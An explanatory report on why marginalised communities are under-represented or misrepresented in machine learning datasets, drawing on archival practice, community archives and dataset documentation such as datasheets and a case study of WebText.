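# Representing Marginalised Communities in Machine Learning Datasets: Participatory Collection, Documentation and Archiving

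## Why are some people missing from the data that machine learning uses?

In machine learning, a developer builds software by giving a program thousands or billions of examples, called training data, rather than by writing rules. The program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit the examples. A benchmark is a separate dataset that developers hold back to test the finished model, by counting how many of its answers match the recorded ones. Many datasets also need annotation, which means attaching labels or descriptions to items, such as the word "wedding" to a photograph or the name of the language to a sentence.

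Most training data for language and image models comes from web scraping, in which a program copies pages in bulk. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, an open archive of public web pages captured since 2008. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counts 194.9 billion page captures in the archive, 58% of which yield a usable amount of text.

Much of that text is sociocultural data, which means text, images, speech or other records that carry information about people's identities, languages, customs and beliefs. A recipe or a sermon is sociocultural data, but a table of boiling points is not. Some groups appear in such records constantly and others hardly at all. In this report, a marginalised community is a group whose members have had little say in what others record about them. The group can be any size, so women, who are about half of the world's people, can be one.

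In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2020) argue that machine learning has neglected the collection of sociocultural data and should learn from archives, which have gathered records of human life for thousands of years. They call the habit of scraping whatever is available "laissez-faire" and want collectors to intervene much earlier. They base their argument on a distinction between two kinds of bias.

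### Historical and representational bias

Historical bias is real inequality that the data reflect accurately. Many countries have never had a woman president, so a model trained on a complete and accurate record of their heads of state would still learn that presidents are men. Jo and Gebru's other example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program computes each word's list from the words that appear near it. Embeddings computed from old books and other historical American texts reproduced the stereotypes of Asians in those texts.

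Representational bias is a gap between the world and its digital record. Jo and Gebru write that social stigma in the United Arab Emirates discourages women from photographing their faces, so a collection of face images from the country will have a smaller share of women than its population does.

Collecting more records, or choosing them better, can narrow a representational gap. It does not address historical bias, where the records are accurate and someone has to decide whether a model should repeat the inequality they show. In practice the two problems are hard to separate, because inequality is often the reason records are missing.

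### From event to web page

A record can be lost at seven stages: creation, preservation, digitisation, online publication, scraping, filtering and labelling. The Emirati photographs are an example of loss at the first stage.

People can also go missing from data when records are not preserved. Jo and Gebru cite the Gestapo officers who burned their files at the end of the Second World War to escape prosecution. Record-keepers can also distort the records they keep. Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Labour of Data Work*, describe how European colonisers kept the historical record in Africa and oversimplified the lives of the people they ruled, partly to justify ruling them. Neither loss is quantified, and it is hard to see how it could be.

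Some languages have been digitised much less than others. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) describes a collection of text and speech in 40 African languages. It contains 2.94 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Amharic but 109 million of Bambara, which is also widely spoken. The paper attributes the position of the best-supplied languages to sustained digitisation and institutional support. The ranking is different for speech. Luganda has little text but more than 1,700 hours of audio, while Kikongo, Kanuri and Fang have little or no audio.

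Someone also has to put the material online. Most web content comes from an active minority of users, who are disproportionately Western, educated and rich, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Wikipedia is a rough measure of the imbalance. Of its 341 active language editions, 53 are African, and the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that together they hold less than 5% of the articles. The German edition alone holds 4.6%. Among the African editions, Afrikaans ranks second, ahead of Swahili, the continent's most widely spoken indigenous language.

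The effect of scraping is harder to isolate, because nobody has a full list of the web to compare a crawl with. Auditors can only measure the combined effect of publication and scraping, often with some filtering included. African languages make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a corpus of over four billion non-English web documents, while Russian makes up 13.3%. English-language data is also uneven. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) traced a sample of pages from C4, a large English corpus, to the countries of their servers. The United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. Nigeria, with tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 0.03% as many pages as the United States did. The gap in authorship is probably smaller, since a Lagos newspaper may well rent server space in Virginia.

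*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, has the same weakness and acknowledges it. It sorted 30.9 billion documents by language and region, using clues in the web address, and placed 1.33 billion in British English and 546 in Malawian Chichewa. Three quarters of all documents had no regional clue, so the audit could have missed Chichewa pages on .com addresses, and the exact ratio between the two counts is unreliable. The counts can also overstate how well a language is represented. In 34% of the language-region pairs with enough text to analyse, more than half the documents came from a single web domain. In some pairs, all of them did, and the domain was typically a multilingual portal or a machine-translated content farm.

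### What quality filters throw away

A raw web crawl contains a lot of spam, menus and pornography, so dataset builders run it through automatic filters. The C4 dataset uses a single month's crawl, from April 2019, and leaves out pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English, and pages containing any word from a blocklist. The blocklist was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

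Dodge and colleagues recovered the documents that the blocklist had removed. These included 42% of the documents in African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak, and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only 31% of a sample of the removed documents fell into clusters that were largely sexual; other clusters dealt with medicine, law and politics. After reading removed pages, the team judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless.

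Newer filters score each page for quality, often by how closely it resembles reference text such as Wikipedia. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports that these filters favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban places. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. They also searched 12 corpora and found African American Language in as few as 0.007% of documents.

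Both studies identify dialect with the same classifier, which was trained on tweets and makes many mistakes. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers check C4 texts that it had selected. Even among texts where the classifier's confidence was above 90%, the speakers recognised features of African American Language in only 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The corpora may therefore contain even less African American Language than the counts suggest, and the removal rates are for text that the classifier labelled as African American Language, whether or not it was. However, many filters, including word lists, have shown bias in the same direction.

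The standard filter for image datasets is CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches its picture. Dataset builders keep the pairs with the highest scores. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other language. This is expected because CLIP learned from English captions, so a low score may only mean that it cannot process the caption's language. Captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities passed less often than captions naming other identities. Among images with a single detected face, software classified 42.1% more as men than as women before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification". The pattern is not universal. In their analysis by race, the filter kept images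 it associated with Black faces at the highest rate and those it associated with Asian faces at the lowest.

Better engineering may reduce the problem. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) concludes that extending an English filter to other languages need not add regional or cultural bias if the original filter and its underlying language model are unbiased, which is a large assumption. *propella-1* (2026) notes that web text differs so much between languages that a single quality threshold will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Using more data can also help. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports gains in cultural diversity and in low-resource languages, those with little digital text, from training on 100 billion image-text pairs. It also found that quality filters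 can reduce the presence of certain cultural contexts, even though they often improve conventional test scores.

Filtering also does not necessarily make a dataset safe. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), one quality filter removed 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other methods had classed as harmful.

### Labels and tests

Even when a record makes it into a dataset, the wrong label can hide it. Hall and colleagues point to a food dataset that assigns one dish, "pottage", to eight African countries, although each cooks its own version with its own ingredients. Because all eight dishes share that label, nobody can find a particular country's version in the data.

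*FineWeb2* (2025) explains that language labels also fail because some languages are much rarer than others in web crawls. In an invented example, a crawl holds a million pages in a large language and 1,000 in a small, closely related one. If a detector mislabels just 1% of the large language's pages as the small language, it adds 10,000 wrong pages to the small language's data. Even if it catches all 1,000 genuine pages, about nine in ten pages labelled as the small language will be in the large one. The FineWeb2 team filtered its data with word lists and asked native speakers of Gilaki, Bavarian and Moroccan Arabic to check samples. *AfroScope* (2026) notes that such errors are widespread in earlier multilingual corpora.

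Benchmarks can omit regions and topics that are present in training data. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared their corpus with 277 cultural benchmarks across 266 combinations of world region and cultural topic. Every combination had at least 50 documents in the corpus, but 56 of them (21%) had no benchmark. The Caribbean had none for 11 of 14 topics. An earlier version of the analysis had shown the Caribbean missing from the training text too, but only because it used a small sample of the English pages. The topic labels are uncertain, since two human annotators agreed only modestly, but the coverage counts held when the team simulated that level of error.

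Scoring rules can also exclude people. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) examined spelling, dates, times and units in 11 text benchmarks and found that American conventions made up between 62.4% and 94.4% of the cases it could classify. When Nayeem and Rafiei rewrote correct answers to DROP, a reading test, in other valid forms, accuracy under the strictest official scoring fell from 100% to 33.3%. The sample was small and the margin of error wide, but even the low end of that margin is a drop of 36 points. They also audited 16 text and image resources, of which 56.2% mentioned who the annotators were and none gave that information in a form that others could check.

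### How the losses multiply

Each stage starts with the records the previous one left, so the proportions kept at each stage multiply. In an invented example, two groups of equal size each produce 1,000 records.

| Stage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Records made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Digitised | 800 (80%) | 200 (20%) |
| Scraped | 400 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| Past the filter | 240 (60%) | 30 (30%) |

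Only 3% of Group B's records survive, compared with 24% of Group A's. Group B is half the population but supplies 11% of the dataset. An engineer who looked only at the filter would see a two-to-one disparity and might try to fix it by raising B's pass rate to 60%. B would still have only 60 records to A's 240, because most of the disparity arose at the scanner.

The common statistical remedy is reweighting, which here means counting each of B's 30 records eight times so that the groups have equal weight. This would give a fair, though noisy, picture of B if the 30 were a random draw from the original 1,000, but such records seldom are. Suppose B consists of shopkeepers and farmers, and only the shopkeepers' papers were scanned. After reweighting, the farmers are still missing, the shopkeepers' records represent all of B, and any mistake in those records counts eight times. Jo and Gebru therefore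 want collectors to intervene before anyone starts sampling or weighting.

### Absence, misdescription and exposure

Most audits measure one kind of harm, absence from the data. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied English captions for 20 everyday things, such as houses, cars and beaches, from three large image datasets. Among captions that named a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0%, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated closely with the size of its economy (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) but, in Re-LAION2B-en, one of the three datasets, only weakly with its population. In Spanish captions, South America's share rose to 26.4%. More than half of the captions named no place, so these figures describe only the captions that did. Systems can fail people who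 are missing from their training data. For example, face recognition models have failed to detect Black faces, which Hall and colleagues link to training sets with too few of them.

People who are in the data can still be misrepresented. When Basu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for cars in India, it produced old, dilapidated ones, although real photographs showed a wide variety. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to judge the African American Language left in C4 after filtering. The speakers marked 24.5% of it as reinforcing stereotypes, but they agreed on this no more than chance would predict, so the percentage is uncertain. They agreed much more on who had written the texts, and judged about half unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts imitating the style. Adding more text of that kind would increase the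 amount of apparent African American Language in the data but make the dataset represent its speakers less accurately.

Exposure is the harm of being easy to find or single out. Jo and Gebru reprint a page from *LIFE* magazine of December 1941, just after Pearl Harbor, that taught readers to tell Japanese faces from Chinese ones, alongside reported uses of face recognition against particular groups. A fuller, better labelled dataset makes this harm worse. Deas and colleagues warn that gathering more African American Language without its speakers' consent could increase the risks to their privacy, and for some communities staying out of a dataset may be safer.

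## How have archives recorded people outside the elite?

An archive is a collection of records kept in order so that people can consult them later, or the organisation that looks after those records. Archives hold letters, minutes, photographs, maps, tapes and digital files. Most of the people who made these records were trying to collect a tax, run a union or keep in touch with a sister, and were not writing for historians.

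Archivists decide which records are worth keeping, which they call appraisal. They then arrange those records and describe them in a catalogue, so that a reader researching a strike or a village can find the right box. Records they decide not to keep are usually destroyed, and readers seldom find material that the catalogue doesn't mention.

### Why archives kept the papers of the powerful

The earliest archives belonged to states, which kept records in order to govern. According to Jo and Gebru, traditional archives concentrated on the documents of governments and social elites and began to record other people in earnest only with the rise of social history in the 1960s.

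Archives often describe people outside the elite from an institution's point of view, partly because powerful institutions produce more paper. A tax office may open thousands of files on farmers who write nothing down themselves, so the farmers appear in the archive only as its officials saw them. Indentured labourers in the Caribbean, who were bound by contract to work for a fixed term, appear in British colonial records in much the same way. *‘It is the politics of visibility’* (Adnan, 2024) describes a project by two academics, Tao Leigh Goffe and Eddie Bruce-Jones, who found ship logs, contracts and court judgments but little about how the labourers lived. They are setting the official documents beside oral histories, novels and music.

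Appraisal narrows the record further. Shilton and Srinivasan (2007) point out in *Participatory Appraisal and Arrangement for Multicultural Archival Collections* that preserving one memory uses staff time, space and money that an archive could have used to preserve another. Archivists have also disagreed about whether their own judgement matters. T. R. Schellenberg's *Modern Archives*, an influential American handbook of 1956, described the job as preserving valuable records and making them available. Jaillant, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) observe in *How can we improve the diversity of archival collections with AI?* that this description treats a record's value as independent of the archivist. On that view, it makes no difference who chooses the records.

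The people who choose what archives keep have mostly been white. Jaillant and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which 97.7% of the British archive workforce identified as white, compared with 87.5% of all British workers. In a 2017 survey of 2,170 American archivists, 87.7% did. These numbers are old, and they do not prove that a different workforce would have kept different records, but a mostly white workforce is less likely to include someone who would recognise the value of an unfamiliar record.

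Among the Yolngu, an Aboriginal people of northern Australia, a performance can be a record that creates and carries cultural memory. An archivist who appraises only documents would miss such records.

### Trouillot's four moments

The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot gave an influential account of how such gaps arise. Trouillot (2015), in *Silencing the past*, a book first published in 1995, argues that silences enter history at four moments:

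1. when people make sources, because they note some events and not others;
2. when people assemble those sources into archives;
3. when people retrieve material from the archives to tell a story;
4. when people decide, in retrospect, which stories are significant.

The first two moments overlap with the losses at creation and preservation described in the previous section, and the last two happen after the records have been archived. Trouillot used the list to explain why one remedy cannot repair every silence, and his book works through three cases that needed different treatment. He did not intend the list as a timeline, since the moments overlap in practice.

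One of Trouillot's cases concerns a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution and whom historians later forgot. The sources were poor, but Trouillot only had to rearrange their evidence to tell the colonel's story. Another case is the revolution itself, in which enslaved people overthrew French rule. Western historians had largely passed over it. Trouillot offers no new facts here, but argues that the revolution was unthinkable to people at the time, so those who produced the sources already treated it as insignificant. The last case is Columbus's first voyage, for which both sources and histories are plentiful. Apparent agreement about its importance hides a long conflict over who could claim Columbus and for what purpose.

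A dataset builder might well recover more forgotten colonels by digitising neglected Haitian papers, but collecting more European writing from the 1790s would mostly add more dismissals of the Haitian Revolution.

### From social history to community archives

In the 1960s, historians turned to workers, migrants, women and others whom political history had ignored, and they needed sources. The historian Howard Zinn told the Society of American Archivists that its members had neglected the experiences of people who were not powerful. Archives began to collect more widely, but often on their own terms. In 1978, William Hagan complained that archives had appropriated Native Americans' history, producing collections about them rather than of them. Shilton and Srinivasan cite both men, along with a 2001 article by Ian Johnston that found little had changed in thirty years.

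In the 1960s and 1970s, Chicano (Mexican American) students and scholars demanded archives of their own history, and the University of California set up collections in Los Angeles and Santa Barbara as a result. Other groups started collections themselves. In this report, a community archive is a collection of records about a group that the group itself owns or runs. Jo and Gebru date the community archive movement in the English-speaking world to the 1970s and cite a report that more than a million people have taken part in Britain alone. They base their account of its purpose on a 2007 article by the British archival scholar Andrew Flinn, who wrote of a need to represent the voices of "non-elites, the grassroots, the marginalized". Under Flinn's definition, a local history project counts as a community archive if the community takes part in it, controls it and owns it, whether or not it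 has a professional archivist.

The volunteer-run Lesbian Herstory Archives began in a New York apartment in the mid-1970s and later moved to a house in Brooklyn. Activists founded the Black Cultural Archives in Brixton, south London, in 1981 to document the history of people of African and Caribbean descent. The artist Rita Keegan, also in Brixton, began an index of women artists of colour and their exhibitions in the 1980s. These founders collected material that few institutions then wanted, such as leaflets, private letters and snapshots.

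The South Asian American Digital Archive (SAADA), which dates from 2008, scans photographs, letters and other items and returns the originals to their owners, so families can contribute without giving anything up. SAADA also has to deal with inequality within the community it serves. *Paying It Forward*, a study of people who recorded their stories for SAADA and for an archive in Texas, describes SAADA's Archival Creators Fellowship, which supports people from groups that the dominant account of South Asian America has left out. These groups include undocumented migrants, working-class and LGBTQ+ people, Indo-Caribbeans, and Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste order. The fellows propose, appraise and curate their own collections. Many record oral histories because few accurate documents about these groups exist.

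### Cataloguing with the people described

Shilton and Srinivasan wanted institutions to share appraisal, arrangement and description with the communities concerned. They based their case on two old archival principles, provenance and original order. Provenance means keeping records together according to who created them, or for what function. Original order means keeping them in their creator's sequence, which shows how the records relate to one another. Both principles put the creator's view of the records ahead of later users' convenience. They argued that archivists who take these principles seriously have to ask the community, since its members know who made a record and what it belongs with.

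Their clearest example comes from the anthropologist James Clifford. The Portland Museum of Art, in Oregon, invited members of the Tlingit, a people of the Pacific Northwest coast, to help describe objects in its collection. The curators expected to learn where each object came from and what it was for. The Tlingit visitors instead used the objects as aids to memory, telling the histories attached to them. The museum had never displayed those histories. Its descriptions covered function and artistry, which mattered less to the Tlingit than the stories.

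Western archives usually credit a record to a person or an organisation, but authorship can also work in other ways. Members of the Kumeyaay, Luiseño, Cupeño and Cahuilla tribes, who helped design an online hub called Tribal PEACE in San Diego County, based provenance on a network of authorship between the tribes. A dataset with a single "author" field could not record such a network. In Boston, Somali migrants building an online archive called Village Voice chose the topics for their own stories and decided which ones to link.

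From these projects, Shilton and Srinivasan drew up a procedure for a new archive, the South Asian Web in Los Angeles:

- Community members upload whatever they consider a record, without a definition from the researchers.
- Focus groups, led in turn by different members of the community, discuss who made each item, how it came about and what connects it to the others.
- Each group tries to agree on common definitions, and the results become the categories of the catalogue.
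- Later contributors use those categories as a starting point and can revise them.

Shilton and Srinivasan planned a trial of this procedure for 2007, so their article contains an argument and a plan but no evidence that the plan works. The third step may be the weak point. They acknowledge that community members do not always agree and that authorship can be hard to settle.

### Ownership and invitation

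Community archives and participatory archives give people different amounts of control, so it is better to keep the terms apart, although Jo and Gebru use them interchangeably. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary defines *participatory archives* by the involvement of community members, especially in appraisal, arrangement and description, but does not require them to own anything.

The archivist of the Southeast Asian Archive at the University of California, Irvine, consulted Vietnamese, Cambodian and Laotian residents about its aims, and the archive collected the stories that mattered to them. This gave the residents real influence over what survives, but the university still owned the archive. Similarly, the Tlingit visitors could change the Portland museum's understanding of its objects, but the museum kept the objects. If such an institution changes its director or loses interest,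 contributors can complain but may have no power to take the records elsewhere.

A group that has custody of its records, meaning physical and legal control over where they are kept and who can access them, can turn researchers away. Some people who run community archives keep their collections because they distrust professional archivists. Even when the group owns the records, individual members still depend on whoever runs the archive. Membership is not fixed either, and *Reciprocal Archival Imaginaries* notes that the boundaries of a community change over time as its members redefine it.

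Many collections fall between the two models. *Situating Community Archives Along the Continuum of Community-Engaged Archival Praxis* (Mattock and Bettine, 2023) places them on a scale of autonomy and independence. A collection can also move along this scale. For example, Keegan's boxes are now in the Women's Art Library at Goldsmiths, University of London. For a machine learning project, the practical test is who controls the files. A company that invites speakers of a language to record themselves and then stores the recordings on its own servers has built at most a participatory archive.

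### What being in an archive does for people

Michelle Caswell, an archival scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, has led much of the research on how community archives affect the people they represent. She starts from symbolic annihilation, a term from Gaye Tuchman's 1978 work on women in the mass media. Caswell (2023) uses it to describe how mostly white university and government archives have ignored, underrepresented or misrepresented communities of colour and LGBTQ+ people. The term therefore covers both absence and misrepresentation, which dataset audits usually treat separately.

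To find out whether a community archive could counter this, Caswell, Cifor and Ramirez (2016), in *'To Suddenly Discover Yourself Existing'*, interviewed South Asian American educators about SAADA. The educators described discovering the archive, its effect on their South Asian American students, and how it made them feel included both in their own community and in American society. Caswell and colleagues named this effect "representational belonging".

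A second study, *‘To Be Able to Imagine Otherwise’*, divided the effect into three parts, based on interviews with 17 founders, volunteers and staff at 12 sites in Southern California. The ontological part is a person's sense that people like them exist. The epistemological part is evidence that their community has a past. The social part is a feeling of belonging, both in the community and in society at large.

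These studies show that an archive can matter a great deal to some people, and they describe how, but they cannot show how common the experience is. The interviewees in the first study were academics, who have more use for an archive than most people do, and Caswell co-founded SAADA. In the second, people assessed the kind of institution they had founded or worked for. Neither study could establish how the same people would have felt about a good collection in an ordinary university library.

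In later focus groups and interviews, Gabiola, Brilmyer and colleagues (2022) found that members of minoritised communities had conflicting wishes about representation. They disagreed about how to honour older generations and how to respect privacy and cultural values. They also had to weigh the history of the community against the histories of individuals in it. An item displayed in an archive can give one member a sense of belonging even though another would have preferred to keep it at home.

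It is also doubtful that a training dataset could provide much of this benefit. The educators found SAADA, looked through it and recognised themselves. Hardly anyone browses the data behind a language model, so the people represented in it would feel the effect only through the model's behaviour, if at all.

### Quality, volunteers and grants

Jo and Gebru cite the historian David Lowenthal for a common objection to community archives, that the quality of a collection falls as more people contribute to it. An untrained contributor may misdate a photograph, lose the envelope that explained it or leave out embarrassing letters. Some critics went further, and Flinn (2009) took the title of a talk, *"A frontal attack on professionalism, standards and scholarship"?*, from their charge. *Democratising or privileging* considers the possibility that a full "democratisation of knowledge" online would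 bypass archivists altogether.

Flinn's talk also presented the opposing view, that independent archives and users' expertise can widen the range of histories people write. The Portland case supports this view, since the trained curators had the poorer descriptions. Shilton and Srinivasan add that archival theory has long required archivists to know a record's creator thoroughly, which makes community members the relevant experts.

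This is a good answer on context but a weaker one on accuracy. A man may know what a photograph meant to his grandmother and still get the year wrong. Such mistakes are tolerable in an archive if the catalogue names the person who supplied the information, because readers can then judge how far to trust it. Programs, however, are normally trained on captions as if they were correct. Lowenthal's objection is therefore stronger for datasets than for archives, unless the builders record who supplied each caption. The size of the effect is unclear, and Jo and Gebru do not measure it.

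Money is the more practical worry. In 2017, Oriental Star Agencies, a Birmingham record shop and label that introduced British listeners to bhangra, closed after 47 years. Adnan reports that the artist Faisal Hussain, whose grandfather had been a friend of the owner, used his family's frozen-food van to rescue 3,000 vinyl records while other people were taking stock to resell. Nobody had time to appraise them carefully. Hussain's organisation, TrueForm Projects, is now archiving the collection with a National Lottery heritage grant. The work is also emotionally hard, because people recording oral histories sometimes break down as they describe racism or the loss of a parent.

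Institutions have more staff, but the participatory approach strains them too. Shilton and Srinivasan admitted that their procedure was too labour-intensive for most archives, many of which already had large backlogs of unprocessed records. They hoped to condense it into a version that took less work.

Funders have tried giving communities equipment and advice. Jo and Gebru describe kits sent to rural areas so that people there could digitise ageing audio and video tapes themselves. More recently, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and SAADA surveyed 113 arts organisations centred on people of colour about what they needed to look after their records. The resulting report, SAADA's *Archiving the Arts*, includes guidelines for organisations that want to preserve their own history.

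Once a grant runs out, an archive still needs money for wages, which kits and guidelines do not provide. A university or museum can offer a building and permanent staff, but usually in exchange for custody of the records. Hussain would rather build a separate library and museum, because he thinks the records need a kind of care he does not see in existing institutions.

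## How do you decide what to collect, and how do you record the decision?

Archivists usually choose a subject or a group of people and then look for records, while most dataset builders start with a source that is easy to copy. For years, the standard dataset for teaching programs to label nouns, verbs and other parts of speech was the Penn Treebank, made up largely of text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Jo and Gebru went through the titles of papers accepted at a 2019 language-processing conference and counted at least seven about Twitter, five about "social media" text and nine about online news.

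A model trained on such a dataset picks up the habits of one newspaper or website, even if its developers meant it for everybody. Jo and Gebru therefore want dataset builders to adopt archivists' routines for choosing records and writing down their reasons.

### Laissez-faire and interventionist collection

Jo and Gebru rank ways of collecting data by how much central supervision they involve. At the laissez-faire end, a program copies whatever it finds, as when face recognition developers took photographs from Flickr. Curatorial archives are at the interventionist end. Staff at the Hoover archives at Stanford University, for example, collect material on the wars and revolutions of the twentieth century and reject what does not fit. Community archives lie in between.

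They do not think one point on the scale suits every project. The scale measures only how tightly someone controls a collection, so an interventionist collection can still be exclusive, as when a state archive accepts only ministers' letters.

Copying from an edited source does not count as intervention either. News editors check their articles, but the *Wall Street Journal* focuses on business and the *Christian Science Monitor* has a religious slant. Commercial outlets choose stories to keep their readers, without considering what a model might learn from them, so the dataset builder still has to ask who produced the material and why.

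### Five lessons from archives

The lessons concern consent, inclusivity, power, transparency, and ethics and privacy.

On consent, Jo and Gebru criticise the usual form of crowdsourcing, in which many people online label items by choosing from the researchers' list. They would let contributors answer in their own words, mark items as sensitive and say who may see them. They base this on Mukurtu, a system in which Indigenous communities store and describe digital material under their own rules for access and circulation. The Catawba, for example, used it to publish a 1993 photograph of a traditional dance with their own labels. Mukurtu can enforce restrictions because people view the material through its software, but anyone who has downloaded a training dataset can ignore a label such as "not for public viewing".

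To make collections more inclusive, "Lessons from Archives" recommends a mission statement, a public statement of whom or what a collection exists to document. The Schlesinger Library at Radcliffe exists to document women's lives. Inland Empire Memories, an alliance of libraries and archives in Southern California, especially emphasises groups largely missing from the historical record. A dataset's mission might be to collect images of women in various occupations. Its builders would then have to look beyond the most convenient website, and other people would know what to contribute later. Collecting this way takes longer than scraping and needs people who know the subject.

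Jo and Gebru's lesson on power is mostly about money. They suggest that institutions form data consortia to share data and costs, as libraries do, because small organisations often cannot afford careful collection. For transparency, they propose that dataset builders record what they add and what they reject, and that several people supervise the choices.

To address ethics and privacy, Jo and Gebru want data collection to become a full-time profession with a code of conduct. Archivists who break their profession's code may have to answer to an ethics panel and can lose membership. Jo and Gebru hope similar rules would help data collectors resist employers who want to cut corners. They acknowledge that archives have no foolproof method of enforcement, and expulsion is a weak threat if employers are willing to hire non-members.

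### The appraisal flow at the Hoover archives

In April 2019, Jo and Gebru interviewed archivists at Hoover about how they decide what to keep. The process has four steps:

1. Mission statement: a committee decides which topics or groups the archive will document.
2. Collection policy: a committee turns the mission into rules about what to collect, what to leave out and where to search.
3. Appraisal: curators decide whether a particular group of sources is worth taking. They consider whether it fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its origin is authentic and what value it will have for future generations.
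4. Processing: staff go through the accepted material by folder or document, index it and update the finding aid, a guide to what the collection holds. They may still discard items that are irrelevant or would invade someone's privacy.

Suppose a team wants photographs of weddings in one city, across religions and incomes. Its policy is to approach temples, registry offices and families, and to avoid stock-photo agencies, whose couples are usually models. A studio then offers 6,000 photographs. Most show large hotel weddings, which the collection already has, so the curator takes only 400, from a poorer district. During processing, a colleague removes 12 of these because a guest's hospital wristband is legible. The team writes down each decision so that a later user can find out why the dataset has so few hotel weddings. A program searching for the word "wedding" would probably have taken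 all 6,000 photographs as well as the agencies' pictures.

Museums work in a similar way, but they also review their collection policies at regular intervals, partly to avoid acquiring too many similar objects (Huang and Liem, 2022, *Social Inclusion in Curated Contexts*). The wedding team would need to review its policy too if, for example, couples in the city began to marry at home.

Jo and Gebru write that such layers of review are unheard of in machine learning. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, argue that engineers do appraise pretraining data, the huge text collections on which developers first train a language model, although they seldom call it appraisal. An engineer who writes a filter to remove low-quality or offensive pages is deciding what is worth keeping, as an archivist does. But the engineer's main aim is to improve the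 model's performance, and most developers publish little about how or why they chose their filters.

### What WebText left out

Jo and Gebru test their ideas on WebText, the dataset that OpenAI's researchers built to train the language model GPT-2. It contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The researchers collected pages linked from Reddit, a discussion site whose users vote posts up or down, if the link had at least three net upvotes. They removed Wikipedia articles, which would have complicated their tests of the model, and used a blocklist to avoid forums with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content.

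The stated aim was to collect a large, varied set of good text. Jo and Gebru infer that Reddit was also chosen because its links were free, quick to gather and up to date, and because machine learning researchers knew the site well enough that nobody would ask for a justification.

The selection rule excludes anything not on the public web, such as most conversation. It also excludes any page that no Reddit user posted or that too few upvoted. Because Reddit operates mainly in English, pages in other languages were unlikely to be selected. A 2013 Pew Research Center survey found that American men were twice as likely as women to use Reddit, and that American users were more likely than other people to be urban and in their late teens or twenties. Votes are also a poor measure of quality, since some come from bots.

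The survey describes the people who chose the pages, who may be quite different from the pages' authors. A retired nurse's blog could enter WebText if young men on Reddit liked it. WebText is therefore biased towards what those users found worth sharing, and this bias is harder to measure than a shortage of women or older people among the authors.

Jo and Gebru then write a mission statement for WebText, which never had one. It gives the dataset's source, size and purpose, restricts its use to research on language models, and describes the selection as "completely non-interventionist" apart from the vote threshold and the removal of Wikipedia. The statement omits the forum blocklist, which they mention elsewhere in the case study. The omission matters because blocklists can remove harmless text about particular groups, as Dodge and colleagues found with C4. Such mistakes are easy to make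 when the statement is written after the data has been collected, because the writer has to reconstruct other people's decisions.

Their other mission statement is for a hypothetical dataset of English from people in the United States who seldom write online, with a focus on colloquial speech across class, education, age and immigration status. To turn this into a collection policy, they compare the country's population with Reddit's users and list who is missing: older generations, women, rural people, people with poor internet access, and residents of neighbourhoods where English is not the main language. Collectors would first ask community archives for material they already hold, then send recording kits or staff to the places on the list to gather interviews and oral histories. A committee that included outside experts would rule on sensitive or extremist text.

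Jo and Gebru give no target size for this collection, but it could never match WebText's 40 gigabytes. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, or about 50 kilobytes of text, so matching WebText would take roughly 800,000 hours of recording. Even an ambitious project of a thousand hours would yield only about an eighth of one per cent as much text. Adding that text to the training data without extra weight would probably change the model very little. It would be more useful for testing how well the model handles these speakers' language, or for a later round of training on their speech alone.

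### Datasheets, data statements and records of selection

Gebru and other researchers had proposed the datasheet before she wrote about archives. It is a structured document in which builders explain why they made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, how people should use it, and how it will be distributed and maintained. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's 2018 data statement is specific to language data. In it, builders explain why they selected the texts and describe the variety of language, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and the demographics of both speakers and annotators.

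These documents are mainly for engineers who want to reuse a dataset, but *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) adds that they can help people whose data are in the dataset seek recourse. Some institutions write for several audiences. *A Checklist to Publish Collections as Data in GLAM Institutions* (2023) describes how the Library of Congress publishes a technical overview of each experimental dataset, a fuller account of its source collection, and a processing plan that covers possible risks to people and communities.

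Archival theory influenced the datasheet. The University of Pittsburgh's *New Open-Access Article* (2026) summarises work by Frances Corry, who asks whether archives could in turn use the transparency practices developed for AI training data to improve what they disclose to their users.

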